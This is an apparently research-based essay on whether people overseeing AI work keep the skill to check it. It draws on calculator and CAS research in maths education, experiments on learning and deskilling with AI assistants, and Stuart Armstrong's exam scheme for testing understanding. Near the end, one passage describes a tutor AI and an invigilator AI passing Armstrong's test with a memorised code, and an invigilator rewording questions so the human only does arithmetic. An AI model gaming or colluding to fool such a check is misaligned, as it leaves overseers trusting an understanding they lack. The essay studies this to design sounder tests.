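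On paper, markers still saw only what students chose to copy from the screen, and students often copied it wrongly. From 2013 to 2021, Victoria trialled a computer-based version of Examination 2 for students who used the program Mathematica in class. They answered in an electronic notebook that combined their calculations and comments, so markers could see how they set up the problem, what output they got and how they used it. Their scores had a similar distribution to those of students with handheld calculators. The trial ended because few schools took part (with about 3% of students), the notebooks took a lot of work to produce, and the pandemic added to the pressure.

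A similar record of an overseer's conversation with an AI assistant would show whether the overseer asked about the missing runs or let the assistant decide what to check.

### Sorting questions about the crashed runs

Kokol-Voljc's classes can help an examiner see which questions about the crashed-runs example would still work if overseers had a calculator or CAS.

| Class | Question for the overseer | What is left for the overseer to do |
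|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Why does it matter what caused the 12 crashes? | Everything |
| Changed | How many crashes must the new procedure have caused for the old one to come out ahead? | Set up the comparison |
| Devalued | What is 22 divided by 212? | Press the keys |
| Testing basic skills | Enter the calculation that counts all 12 crashes as errors. | See which numbers go where |
| Rediscovered | Invent three accounts of the crashes: one that favours each procedure and one that leaves the matter open. | Everything |

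For the question in the "changed" row, the overseer has to realise that each crash the new procedure caused adds a run as well as an error. With *k* such crashes the error rate is (10 + *k*)/(200 + *k*), and software can find the value of *k* at which this passes 8%. In the basic-skills question, the correct entry is (10 + 12)/(200 + 12), which gives 10.4%. Without the brackets the calculator returns 22.06, and an overseer who knows what an error rate is will see at once that something is wrong.

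The wording of a question matters here too, as it did with "derivative" and "slope". "What is 22 divided by 212?" doesn't test the overseer's understanding, while "What is the new procedure's error rate?" requires the overseer to decide which runs count. An AI assistant with the run log may be able to answer both, along with every question in the table, so the examiner also has to control when overseers can use it.

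Victoria's two papers offer a model, but examiners should be wary of adding the marks together. The unaided paper is worth 40 marks and the assisted one 80, so a candidate who gets 10 on the first and 75 on the second scores 71% overall. That may be fair for a student who will always have software. But an overseer whose job includes catching the assistant's mistakes should fail with 10 out of 40 on the unaided paper, whatever the other mark.

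## What people need to know to check a computer algebra system

An overseer who gets 22.06 for an error rate can reject it without redoing the division, because no error rate can be above 1. In *Algebraic Insight*, Pierce and Stacey (2002) write that watching students use calculators convinced most mathematics teachers that using one well takes a lot of knowledge about arithmetic, even though long calculations by hand no longer matter much in themselves. They then ask what people need to know when a machine does the algebra.

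### Algebraic insight

Pierce and Stacey call the knowledge needed to check a computer algebra system (CAS) *algebraic insight*. Pierce (2005) explains in *Algebraic Insight Underpins the Use of CAS for Modelling* that a CAS helps with only one stage of solving a real problem, getting from a mathematical question to a mathematical answer. Somebody still has to turn the problem into mathematics, and needs algebraic insight to control and monitor what the software does with it.

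One part of algebraic insight is *algebraic expectation*, the ability to look at an expression and anticipate what an answer should be like. According to Vincent, Pierce and Bardini in *Structure sense*, this requires knowing conventions, such as the order of operations; seeing structure, for example that 2*x* + 1 is a factor of (2*x* + 1)² − 3(2*x* + 1); and picking out key features, such as the dominant term and the type of solution to expect. The other part is the ability to *link representations*, moving between a formula, a graph and a table.

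People need to understand algebraic structure because software often returns an answer in an unexpected form. A student who simplifies sin²*x* + 2 sin *x* cos *x* + cos²*x* by hand might get (sin *x* + cos *x*)², then see 1 + sin 2*x* on the screen. A student who can't see that the two are equal may reject a correct answer.

An answer can also have an exception that the user has to find. In *Can I Bring My Calculator to the Exam?*, Roanes-Lozano (2022) uses Maple to solve the equations *ax* + *y* = 0 and *x* − *y* = 2. Maple gives *x* = 2/(*a* + 1) and *y* = −2*a*/(*a* + 1) without a warning. A user who looks at the denominators will notice that they are zero when *a* is −1, in which case the equations have no solution.

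### Three solutions out of 47

*How Might Computer Algebra Systems Change the Role of Algebra in the School Curriculum?* (Heid, Thomas and Zbiek, 2013) describes an equation for which a computer algebra system's output is easy to misread. If a student asks the system to solve ln *x* = 5 sin *x*, both the typical output and a graph in the usual window suggest three solutions.

A student with algebraic insight knows that 5 sin *x* oscillates between −5 and 5 forever, while ln *x* keeps rising slowly. The two curves can therefore keep meeting until ln *x* passes 5, at about *x* = 148, far beyond the edge of the usual graphing window. The sine curve has 24 crests before that point. The logarithm crosses the first crest once and each of the others twice, so there are 47 solutions.

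The student doesn't need the exact number to see that three is too few. Heid and colleagues report that students who reasoned this way concluded that there were many solutions, but not infinitely many. Putting the three answers back into the equation would not have revealed the other 44, because all three are correct. The write-up in the crashed-runs example had the same problem, since every number in it was right but 12 runs were missing.

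A graph can be misleading. Roanes-Lozano gives the curve *y* = 99.99*x*² − 200*x* + 100, which dips 0.01 below the *x*-axis and crosses it twice, at 100/101 and 100/99. Plotted from −1 to 2, the curve seems to touch the axis at a single point. Solving the equation symbolically gives both crossings, so a user needs to be able to check the graph and the symbolic solution against each other.

Passing examinations does not guarantee this kind of insight. Vincent and colleagues studied first-year students at universities in Victoria who had taken Mathematical Methods or an equivalent at school. One student correctly multiplied (3 − 4*i*)/(1 − *i*) by (1 + *i*)/(1 + *i*), but she was following a memorised routine and could not say why it worked. She did not recognise (1 − *i*)(1 + *i*) as a difference of two squares. Vincent and colleagues give examples rather than frequencies, and they stress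 that many other students had a sound grasp. For *First-Year University Students' Difficulties with Mathematical Symbols* (2017), Pierce and Begg interviewed 21 lecturers and tutors. One said that students who could solve a problem in *x* and *y* were lost when the letters became *p* and *q*. Pierce and Begg add that markers tend to assume a correct final answer came from correct thinking.

### How a device becomes a usable tool

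To check a computer algebra system, people need to know how the particular program behaves as well as the algebra. Researchers in France borrowed the term *instrumental genesis* from ergonomics for the process by which a device becomes a usable tool for a particular person. During this process, people adapt the device to their purposes, and using it changes how they work.

Maple gives (ln(−1))² as −π². This may baffle a new user, because the square of a real number can't be negative. An experienced user knows that Maple works with complex numbers by default and can switch to real ones. Software also simplifies (*x*² − 1)/(*x*² − 2*x* − 3) to (*x* − 1)/(*x* − 3). When *x* is −1, the simplified version equals one half, but the original has no value. The system that Heid and colleagues use draws the graph without a gap at that point, though it warns that the result may have a larger domain than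 the input. The warning helps only users who know what a domain is and have learned to take the message seriously.

Pierce and Stacey (2002), in *Monitoring Effective Use of Computer Algebra Systems*, followed 21 undergraduates through a 15-week calculus course in which they could use the program Derive. Early on, 40% either watched passively or tried things at random. Late in the course, 90% used the program with some plan in mind. Technical difficulties rose again for half the class towards the end, when trigonometry brought new commands and some students who had avoided the program had to learn it. Students often checked that they were using Derive correctly by giving it problems they were confident of solving by hand. The study was small, and the teacher was also the researcher.

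One student, Jennifer, had trouble with Derive's commands, which Pierce and Stacey linked to her trouble with ordinary mathematical notation. Her teacher could therefore learn something about her understanding from her mistakes at the keyboard. Much of this evidence is lost with an AI assistant, because students can make requests in ordinary language. Oates, in *Generative AI in teaching mathematics*, suggests that learning to use the tool may now include learning to write good prompts. But a clumsy prompt can still get an excellent answer, so prompts are weaker evidence of what a student understands than Derive commands were.

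### Getting a result and learning from it

The French researcher Michèle Artigue distinguishes two kinds of value in a technique. Its *pragmatic value* is how well it gets results, including how quickly and over what range of problems. Its *epistemic value* is what using it teaches about the objects involved. She observes that people mostly judge techniques by their pragmatic value.

Software can also help students understand mathematics. Heid and colleagues describe lessons by Carolyn Kieran and Paul Drijvers in which 15-year-olds factored expressions of the form *x*ⁿ − 1. Students who knew the general rule would expect *x*⁴ − 1 to become (*x* − 1)(*x*³ + *x*² + *x* + 1), but the software returned (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)(*x*² + 1). To reconcile the two, they had to see that the longer factor could be factored further. This led them to conjecture that *x* + 1 is a factor whenever *n* is even,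 which they then had to prove.

Researchers had designed those lessons to produce such surprises. According to research that Heid and colleagues cite, when teachers used CAS on their own initiative, students mostly used it to get answers or check their written work, and rarely to explore ideas. Access to a tool with epistemic value evidently doesn't guarantee that people will learn from it.

The distinction also shows what an overseer may lose by delegating a dull task. Suppose an overseer used to copy the result of every run into a spreadsheet before calculating an error rate. The copying had little pragmatic value, since a program could do it faster. But an overseer who copied 212 rows and then read that the new procedure had 200 runs would probably wonder about the other 12. If an AI now reads the log and reports only the rate, the overseer saves an hour but no longer has that chance to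 notice the discrepancy.

### Whether hand skills have to come first

If working by hand teaches people something they need for checking, perhaps they should do it before they use the software. The Austrian mathematician Bruno Buchberger proposed such a rule in 1989. While students are learning a topic, they should treat it as a white box and do every step by hand. After that, they can move on and use the software as a black box. For instance, they would learn to integrate by hand, and later let the software do the integrals that come up in differential equations.

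Heid (1988), in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus Using the Computer as a Tool*, had already tried something close to the reverse. For the first 12 weeks of a calculus course, 39 college students in two classes studied the concepts while graphing and algebra programs did the routine work. They practised the skills only in the last three weeks. They understood the concepts better than a conventional class of 100 students who had practised the skills for all 15 weeks, and did almost as well on a final exam on those skills.

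This is strong evidence that some people can understand a derivative before they can calculate one fluently. But Heid compared whole classes, so differences between the classes may explain part of the result. Her students did eventually practise by hand, and an examination at the end of the course can't show how long the skills lasted. She also didn't set out to measure whether they could catch the software's mistakes, which is what matters most for an overseer.

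Later studies mostly agree with Heid's 1988 study. A 2013 chapter by Heid and colleagues cites calculus courses studied by Palmiter and by Judson, and several trials of an algebra course built around software, in which students learned the concepts without losing skill with symbols. A 2002 review, quoted in the *ICME 11 Proceedings*, found that CAS did not weaken by-hand skills or slow their development. Heid worked on the 1988 study, the review and the chapter, so they are not independent judgements. The chapter also mentions a study by Thomas and Rickhuss in which the CAS group did no better, and concludes that how a course uses the software matters.

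Most of these courses were also designed to use CAS well. In French schools during the 1990s, researchers noticed that teachers with the new software stressed concepts and neglected what technical work contributes to learning algebra. Artigue's point about epistemic value was partly a response to this. A student who never manipulates an expression may not develop the expectations needed to notice a strange output.

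Buchberger's rule therefore seems too strict about order, but Heid's result does not show that people can skip either the concepts or the skills. For an overseer, starting with the concepts is safer. Someone can learn why missing data distort a comparison before they can write the program that makes the comparison, and the program's author may never have learned why.

### What changes with an AI assistant

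Osano accepts that calculators and CAS did not cause the collapse in competence that many people feared, but denies that this settles whether AI will cause one. Osano thinks delegating to the older tools was safe because students built a base of knowledge first and the tools did only a limited part of the work. Heid's course meets the first condition only if that base consists of concepts, since her students did most of their hand calculation last. Osano thinks AI breaks the second condition in two ways.

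Calculators are limited in *scope*. They can't formulate a model, construct a proof or explain a result, so people still had to learn to do those things. Similarly, the software Heid's students used could differentiate a function but couldn't explain what the derivative meant, so they had to spend the 12 weeks finding out. Students on the same course today could ask an AI assistant every conceptual question as well, and might reach week 12 with good answers and little understanding.

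The other is *legibility*. According to Osano, a calculator is reliable within its domain and gives no answer outside it, whereas generative AI can be fluently and confidently wrong without showing where its competence ends. But a CAS can also give an answer when it can't fully solve a problem, as when it lists only three of 47 solutions. Its failures are still easier to learn, because the same version given the same command will normally fail in the same way. The undergraduates who tested Derive on familiar problems were relying on this. An AI assistant's correct answer to a familiar problem is weaker evidence that it will answer the next one correctly, and a new model may have different weaknesses.

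A third difference, which matters more to examiners than to teachers, is that a student can ask an AI assistant to explain an answer. If a student with only a CAS says that ln *x* = 5 sin *x* has more than three solutions and the examiner asks how they know, the student has to explain it themselves. An examiner who wants to test algebraic insight can therefore often allow a CAS, but has to take the assistant away.

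Education has adapted to more capable tools before, but each time examiners could move their questions to something the new tool could not do. Oates notes that people asked the same anxious questions about CAS as they had about calculators twenty years earlier. Roanes-Lozano shows that a CAS can already act as a "live cheat sheet". When asked to differentiate *f*(*x*)*g*(*x*) for unspecified functions, it returns the product rule, which teachers might have regarded as a question of theory. In 2022 Roanes-Lozano still thought that turning a problem in words into mathematics required human thought, "at least until AI develops much more". AI has since developed much more, and examiners now have far fewer kinds of question that it cannot answer.

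AI is becoming more reliable, which helps anyone who needs the right answer but makes the examiner's problem worse. The best current models should rarely make the elementary slips Oates lists, such as expanding 5(*x* − 2) to 5*x* − 2. But the remaining errors look just like correct answers, and a better assistant also gives the student better replies to the examiner's follow-up questions.

### Construct before you delegate

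Osano proposes two principles for deciding what students may delegate. The first, "construct before you delegate", means that students should build the knowledge they need to understand and check a type of work before they delegate it. The second is the rule mentioned earlier, that students should delegate no more than they can verify.

Constructing does not require doing everything by hand. Learning researchers disagree about whether beginners should start with worked examples or struggle with a problem first, but Osano observes that both sides expect the student to do some of the reasoning. Worked examples help when students explain the steps to themselves. In the course Osano sketches, students begin without AI, then have it criticise explanations they have already written, and later discuss their own strategies with it. They may delegate a type of work to AI only after showing that they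 can find faults in its version.

For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, the AI might claim that (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (1, −1), not (3, −3), so the eigenvalue is 1. Osano says that a student who could not have constructed the eigenvectors can't run this check. This claim contradicts Osano's point that people can confirm some answers they could not have produced. Where such checks exist, the second principle permits delegation that the first, read strictly, would forbid.

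The first principle matters more when no simple check is available. Osano's example is a lake where people want to know how many fish they can catch each year. In a standard model, a stock of *P* tonnes grows by *rP*(1 − *P*/*K*) tonnes a year, where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the most the lake can support. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of *K*, so the largest sustainable catch is *rK*/4 tonnes a year. If *K* is 10,000 tonnes and surveys estimate *r* at 0.40, an AI might report a sustainable catch of 1,000 tonnes, and its arithmetic would be right. The table shows what happens if the surveys have overestimated *r*.

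| Yearly catch | If *r* is 0.40 | If *r* is really 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | The stock can hold at 5,000 tonnes, but collapses after any fall below that | The stock shrinks by at least 100 tonnes a year until none is left |
| 800 tonnes | The stock settles at about 7,240 tonnes and recovers if it stays above 2,760 | The stock settles at about 6,670 tonnes and recovers if it stays above 3,330 |

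The person checking the calculation has to ask how certain *r* is and what happens if its value is wrong, because redoing the calculation would not reveal the danger. Osano argues that only someone who has worked through the model will think to ask this. That is doubtful, because a fisheries manager who has seen a stock collapse might ask it without being able to solve the equation, and so might someone who has learned to distrust any recommendation that sits exactly at a limit.

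Osano acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposed sequence, and that AI may build the same understanding in other ways. For instance, it could withhold the answer and prompt the student to attempt the problem. The requirement to construct first is a precaution, and it may be stricter than necessary for overseers. Somebody who has reviewed 500 analyses, and later learned what was wrong with the bad ones, might spot dropped runs as reliably as somebody who has carried out 50. But the reviewer would need to have learned of their mistakes from a source other than the AI, because otherwise they may have learned only what the AI tends to say.

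## Experiments comparing AI-assisted work with unaided understanding

Osano's advice to construct before delegating assumes that people learn less from work an AI does for them. Researchers have tested this assumption by letting some people use an assistant, taking it away, and measuring what everyone can do alone. Most of these experiments involve people learning something new, so the results may not apply to experts.

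### Learning a new skill with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to finish as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write both programs outright. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

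The people who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%). The averages were 0.74 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*). If the scores follow a bell curve, a person who worked without the assistant would outscore one who had it about 70% of the time. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, but all 26 who had it finished the second program, while four of the other 26 ran out of time. An examiner who saw only the finished programs would therefore have ranked the assistant group higher, even though it scored lower.

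The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are closest to an overseer's job. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned by fixing their errors.

Not everyone who used the assistant did badly. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using it:

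| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
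| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people in the top row got their code in much the same way as the four who scored 39%, but differed in what they asked afterwards. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been better programmers who also asked better questions.

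A field experiment in school mathematics gives firmer evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers decided which kind each student got. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students. The students came from about 50 classrooms in Turkey and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. All the students then sat an exam without help.

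During practice, students using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. In the exam, which students took without AI, the GPT Base students' grades were 17% lower than the control group's. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group despite their much higher practice grades, and an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports no gain for them. So GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented the drop in exam grades.

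### When AI helped people learn

One careful experiment found that students learned more when they had access to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it. Students in randomly chosen sessions could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and 68% of them did. On a supervised test without AI, the students who had been given access scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the advantage was still 5.1 points. Students with access broke the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

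How students used the AI mattered here too. Those who mainly had it explain concepts kept their test gains, while those who had it draft the essay wrote better essays only while they could use it. Again, students chose how to use the AI rather than being assigned a use.

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would have to demonstrate what they had learned and that their performance would affect their pay. The programmers learning Trio were trying to finish quickly and received a flat fee. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues that are consistent with this explanation. People who handed mental work to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost disappeared when they knew the test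 was coming, even if they had to use the tool. If overseers behave similarly, telling them to expect an unaided test could improve their understanding even before they take it.

An unaided test needs supervision, however. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with a stricter warning, about 25% did. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform where they could record screens. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results on later supervised tests fell, while their results on unsupervised ones rose. These data are observational, but they show how an examiner could mistake rising unsupervised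 scores for better understanding when students were learning less.

### Understanding work that an AI wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a particular piece of work that an AI did for them. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a website. One group used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be asked questions afterwards.

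The agent's users built better websites in less time than the chatbot group, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, although they started from better code. Students' scores on an earlier skills quiz predicted website quality only in the chatbot group. With the agent, beginners built websites as good as experienced students' but still understood their code less well, so the difference in comprehension did not show in the websites.

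The agent's users did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on those about how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed. Those questions come closest to the definition of understanding used here, but they also included the code, so students could work out the answer on the spot. The agent's users may have lost track of what their code contained without losing the ability to reason about it.

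Other experiments found deficits of different sizes. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT averaged 0.89 on a coding assessment, and those without it averaged 0.69. On an unaided quiz immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.41 and the other group 0.53, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But one quiz question asked students to recall a line of their code, which they could fail to do even if they understood the program.

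Oertel and colleagues compared the same people in both conditions and found a smaller gap. Each of 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a language model, then looked for errors that the researchers had added. They found 88.5% of the errors in their own code and 80% in the code written with the model, and took about 28% longer to find each error in the latter. Using the model still seems worthwhile on a task this small, because it saved them ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute of checking.

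They found only 66.9% of the errors in code they had never seen. Unseen code is probably the better comparison for many overseers, who receive a finished analysis from an AI without having spent 15 minutes getting it to work.

Using AI to read existing code may neither help nor hurt understanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 3.22 out of 4 with AI help and 3.23 without. Because both averages are close to the maximum, a benefit would be hard to detect.

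Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Newer agents can finish longer tasks with less involvement from the user, so people may learn even less about the result. However, better explanations could also teach them more.

### Whether people know what they understand

An examiner cannot rely on asking people whether they understand something, because people often think they do when they don't. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories.

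The evidence is mixed on whether people who have used AI judge their own learning accurately. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Turkish students who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. But the students with the coding agent recognised that they understood less than the chatbot group did, and the programmers who learned Trio with an assistant reported learning less than those without one. In the undergraduate experiment, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect.

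People may therefore sense that they understand AI-written work less well but still feel they understand it well enough. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding for Oertel and colleagues, 18 gave the same rating to the code they wrote alone and the code they wrote with the model. The ratings were informative, since a rating one point higher was associated with finding errors about 20% faster. But 27 of the 33 rated their understanding of the AI-assisted code at four or five out of five, so nearly all participants would probably have said yes if asked only whether they understood it.

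This casts doubt on sign-off forms that ask "Do you understand this work?" People in the experiments lost nothing by admitting that they didn't, whereas answering "no" on a form holds up the work and may look like incompetence. Suppose that 95% of overseers who understand an analysis tick "yes", as do 80% of those who don't. A "yes" would then raise the probability that an overseer understands from 50% to only 54%. A "no" is much more useful because few people would falsely claim ignorance, so organisations should make it easy to give.

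Rozenblit and Keil's method suggests a better form, on which overseers write down what the conclusion depends on before rating their understanding. Writing this explanation might expose a gap they had not noticed. But an overseer who pastes in the assistant's explanation doesn't test their own understanding this way, and may become more confident. Overseers have to write their explanation before they consult the AI, which a form can't enforce.

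### Skills that people already had

Fan distinguishes between using a skill and forming one, and points out that the same person can be doing both in different subjects. Most of the programmers learning Trio were professionals, but they were new to that library. Their results show how AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but don't show that experts lose skills they already have.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on fractions. One group had GPT-5 for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who worked alone throughout (*d* = −0.45), and skipped more of them. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI help let weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment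 with 585 people added an unaided pretest to fix this flaw and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77% (*d* = −0.20).

Adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group had practiced less just before the test, and some may have stopped trying because nobody's pay depended on the answers. The result is a reason to worry about how people work just after losing an assistant, but it isn't evidence of lasting damage.

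The classic argument that automation does lasting damage to people's skills comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In it, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating an industrial process leaves people to monitor it and take over when it fails. Their skills fade from disuse, yet the situations the machine can't handle are the unusual ones, which demand more skill than routine operation. She also saw that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. Bodkin and colleagues apply her argument to AI research, where today's overseers learned by writing code and running experiments, which their successors may never do themselves.

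The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using such software for some procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

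A drop of six percentage points in doctors' performance this quickly is a serious concern, but the study was observational. It compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors' rates were 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors' rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, their rate after AI was not significantly different from their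 rate before it. AI improved the less experienced doctors' results while they had it, but had no clear lasting effect in either direction.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have largely ignored the software, since it did not improve their results, and so had little chance to become dependent on it. The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, and ordinary improvement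 over that time could have hidden a loss.

Neither study tested the kind of reasoning the crashed-runs example requires. Spotting a polyp depends largely on looking carefully, and an expert might stop checking for missing runs long before forgetting that they can bias a result.

### How long a test result stays good

No study has followed overseers long enough to show when a certificate should expire. The evidence on learners covers weeks at most. The undergraduates had kept most of their gains after one week, and Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others 45 days later. If AI caused the decline in the Polish result, that result suggests that three months might be enough for experts to decline noticeably.

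A cautious examiner could retest overseers three months after they stop doing the work themselves and lengthen the interval if their scores hold up. The time since an overseer last practised probably matters more than the time since they were certified, so someone who still analyses some data by hand may need retesting less often than someone who approves AI-run analyses all day.

A short retest will miss most declines in an individual. If an overseer who used to judge 80% of analyses correctly now judges 70% correctly, the expected score on ten write-ups drops by one mark, a difference that could easily happen by chance. But if 20 overseers decline by the same amount, the examiner can compare 200 answers from the first test with 200 from the second. If the answers are independent, a decline of that size would produce a statistically significant difference about two times in three. An organisation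 could therefore detect a decline among its overseers as a group before it could identify which of them had declined.

Overseers who know the date of an unaided retest can study for it, and if skills return with practice, their scores will show what they can recover rather than how skilled they are when approving work on an ordinary day. But overseers who never expect a test have less reason to learn from the AI's work. The examiner can mostly avoid both problems by announcing that there will be retests without saying when.

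## Testing with unseen questions

A surprise retest won't help if the overseer has memorised the answers, so the examiner needs questions that nobody could prepare for one by one. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong designed a strict test of this kind in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017).

### Armstrong's examination

Armstrong wanted an AI to give people understanding as well as true statements. An AI might truthfully say that a plan will reduce cancer, but leave out that it does so by killing everyone. It might also say something true that is too technical for anyone to use. He proposed rewarding the AI only when the person it has taught can answer a question about the subject. The test has five steps:

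1. The designers assemble a huge set of yes-or-no questions. On the evidence available at the start, each answer is about as likely to be yes as no, and the set includes the opposite of every question.
2. One AI, acting as a tutor, gets new evidence and explains to the human what it has concluded.
3. The human leaves the tutor, and a computer picks one question at random.
4. Another AI, which Armstrong compares to an exam invigilator, puts the question into words the human can understand. It doesn't have the new evidence, and it can't see or hear the human.
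5. The human answers alone, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

Memorising answers is useless because the question set is so large. If there were only 100 questions, the tutor could have the human memorise 80 answers and guess the rest, and the human would be right 90% of the time. With a million questions, memorising 1,000 answers raises the success rate from 50% to 50.05%. Always saying "no" doesn't help either, because half the answers are "yes". The invigilator has to be ignorant, or it could give the answer away in its wording. If it could talk with the human, it could work out what the tutor had told them and reason from that.

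Testing people after every conversation would take too long, so Armstrong would do it only occasionally and without warning. Because a test could follow any conversation, the tutor has to teach properly every time. An employer could test overseers the same way after they approve work. An overseer who approves 500 analyses a year, with a 2% chance of a test after each, would take about ten tests. Two questions per test would give about 20 answers a year, all from ordinary working days.

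One question per test is enough for Armstrong's purpose, because the rewards shape the AI over many conversations. But one question can't show whether a particular person understands, since half of all guessers would get it right. With 20 balanced questions and a pass mark of 16, only about 0.6% of guessers would pass.

### Passing with a memorised code

Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested a way to cheat. The tutor compresses its most useful information into a short code and has the human memorise it using a memory palace, an imagined building full of vivid objects. The invigilator then turns every question into one about the objects, such as whether the third one has a warm colour, so the human can answer correctly without understanding anything.

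Armstrong replied that the invigilator gets no information from the human, so it would have to word its question without knowing what they had memorised. He conceded that the trick could still work if the human were able and willing to cooperate. But he thought it was brittle, because both AIs need to know the exact code, and designers might break it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He left open whether memorised data would beat something close to understanding when there are more than a billion possible questions.

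In the crashed-runs example, suppose the tutor has the overseer memorise a red ball if the new procedure caused the crashes and a blue ball if a power cut did. The invigilator doesn't know the cause, but it knows how the verdict depends on the cause. When the question is whether the old procedure made fewer errors, it asks the overseer, "Is the ball red?" The overseer answers correctly, although the invigilator did all the reasoning. Even a billion questions give little protection against this if they all depend on a few facts.

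This can happen without the AIs colluding. A helpful invigilator might reword "Which procedure made fewer errors?" as "Is 22 errors in 212 runs worse than 16 in 200?", which leaves the overseer with only the arithmetic to do. Both problems become much less likely if a person words the questions, or at least checks them.

Armstrong needed an AI invigilator because he had in mind questions that people can't understand in their original form. One commenter struggled to think of a subject where a computer could generate a vast number of such questions and an AI could then make them understandable. Most overseers approve work that people can ask about in ordinary language, so their examiners usually don't need the invigilator.

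### Predicting what a system will do

Researchers who study explanations of AI have often tested people on unseen cases. They call the ability to predict a system's output *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and an explanation, and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

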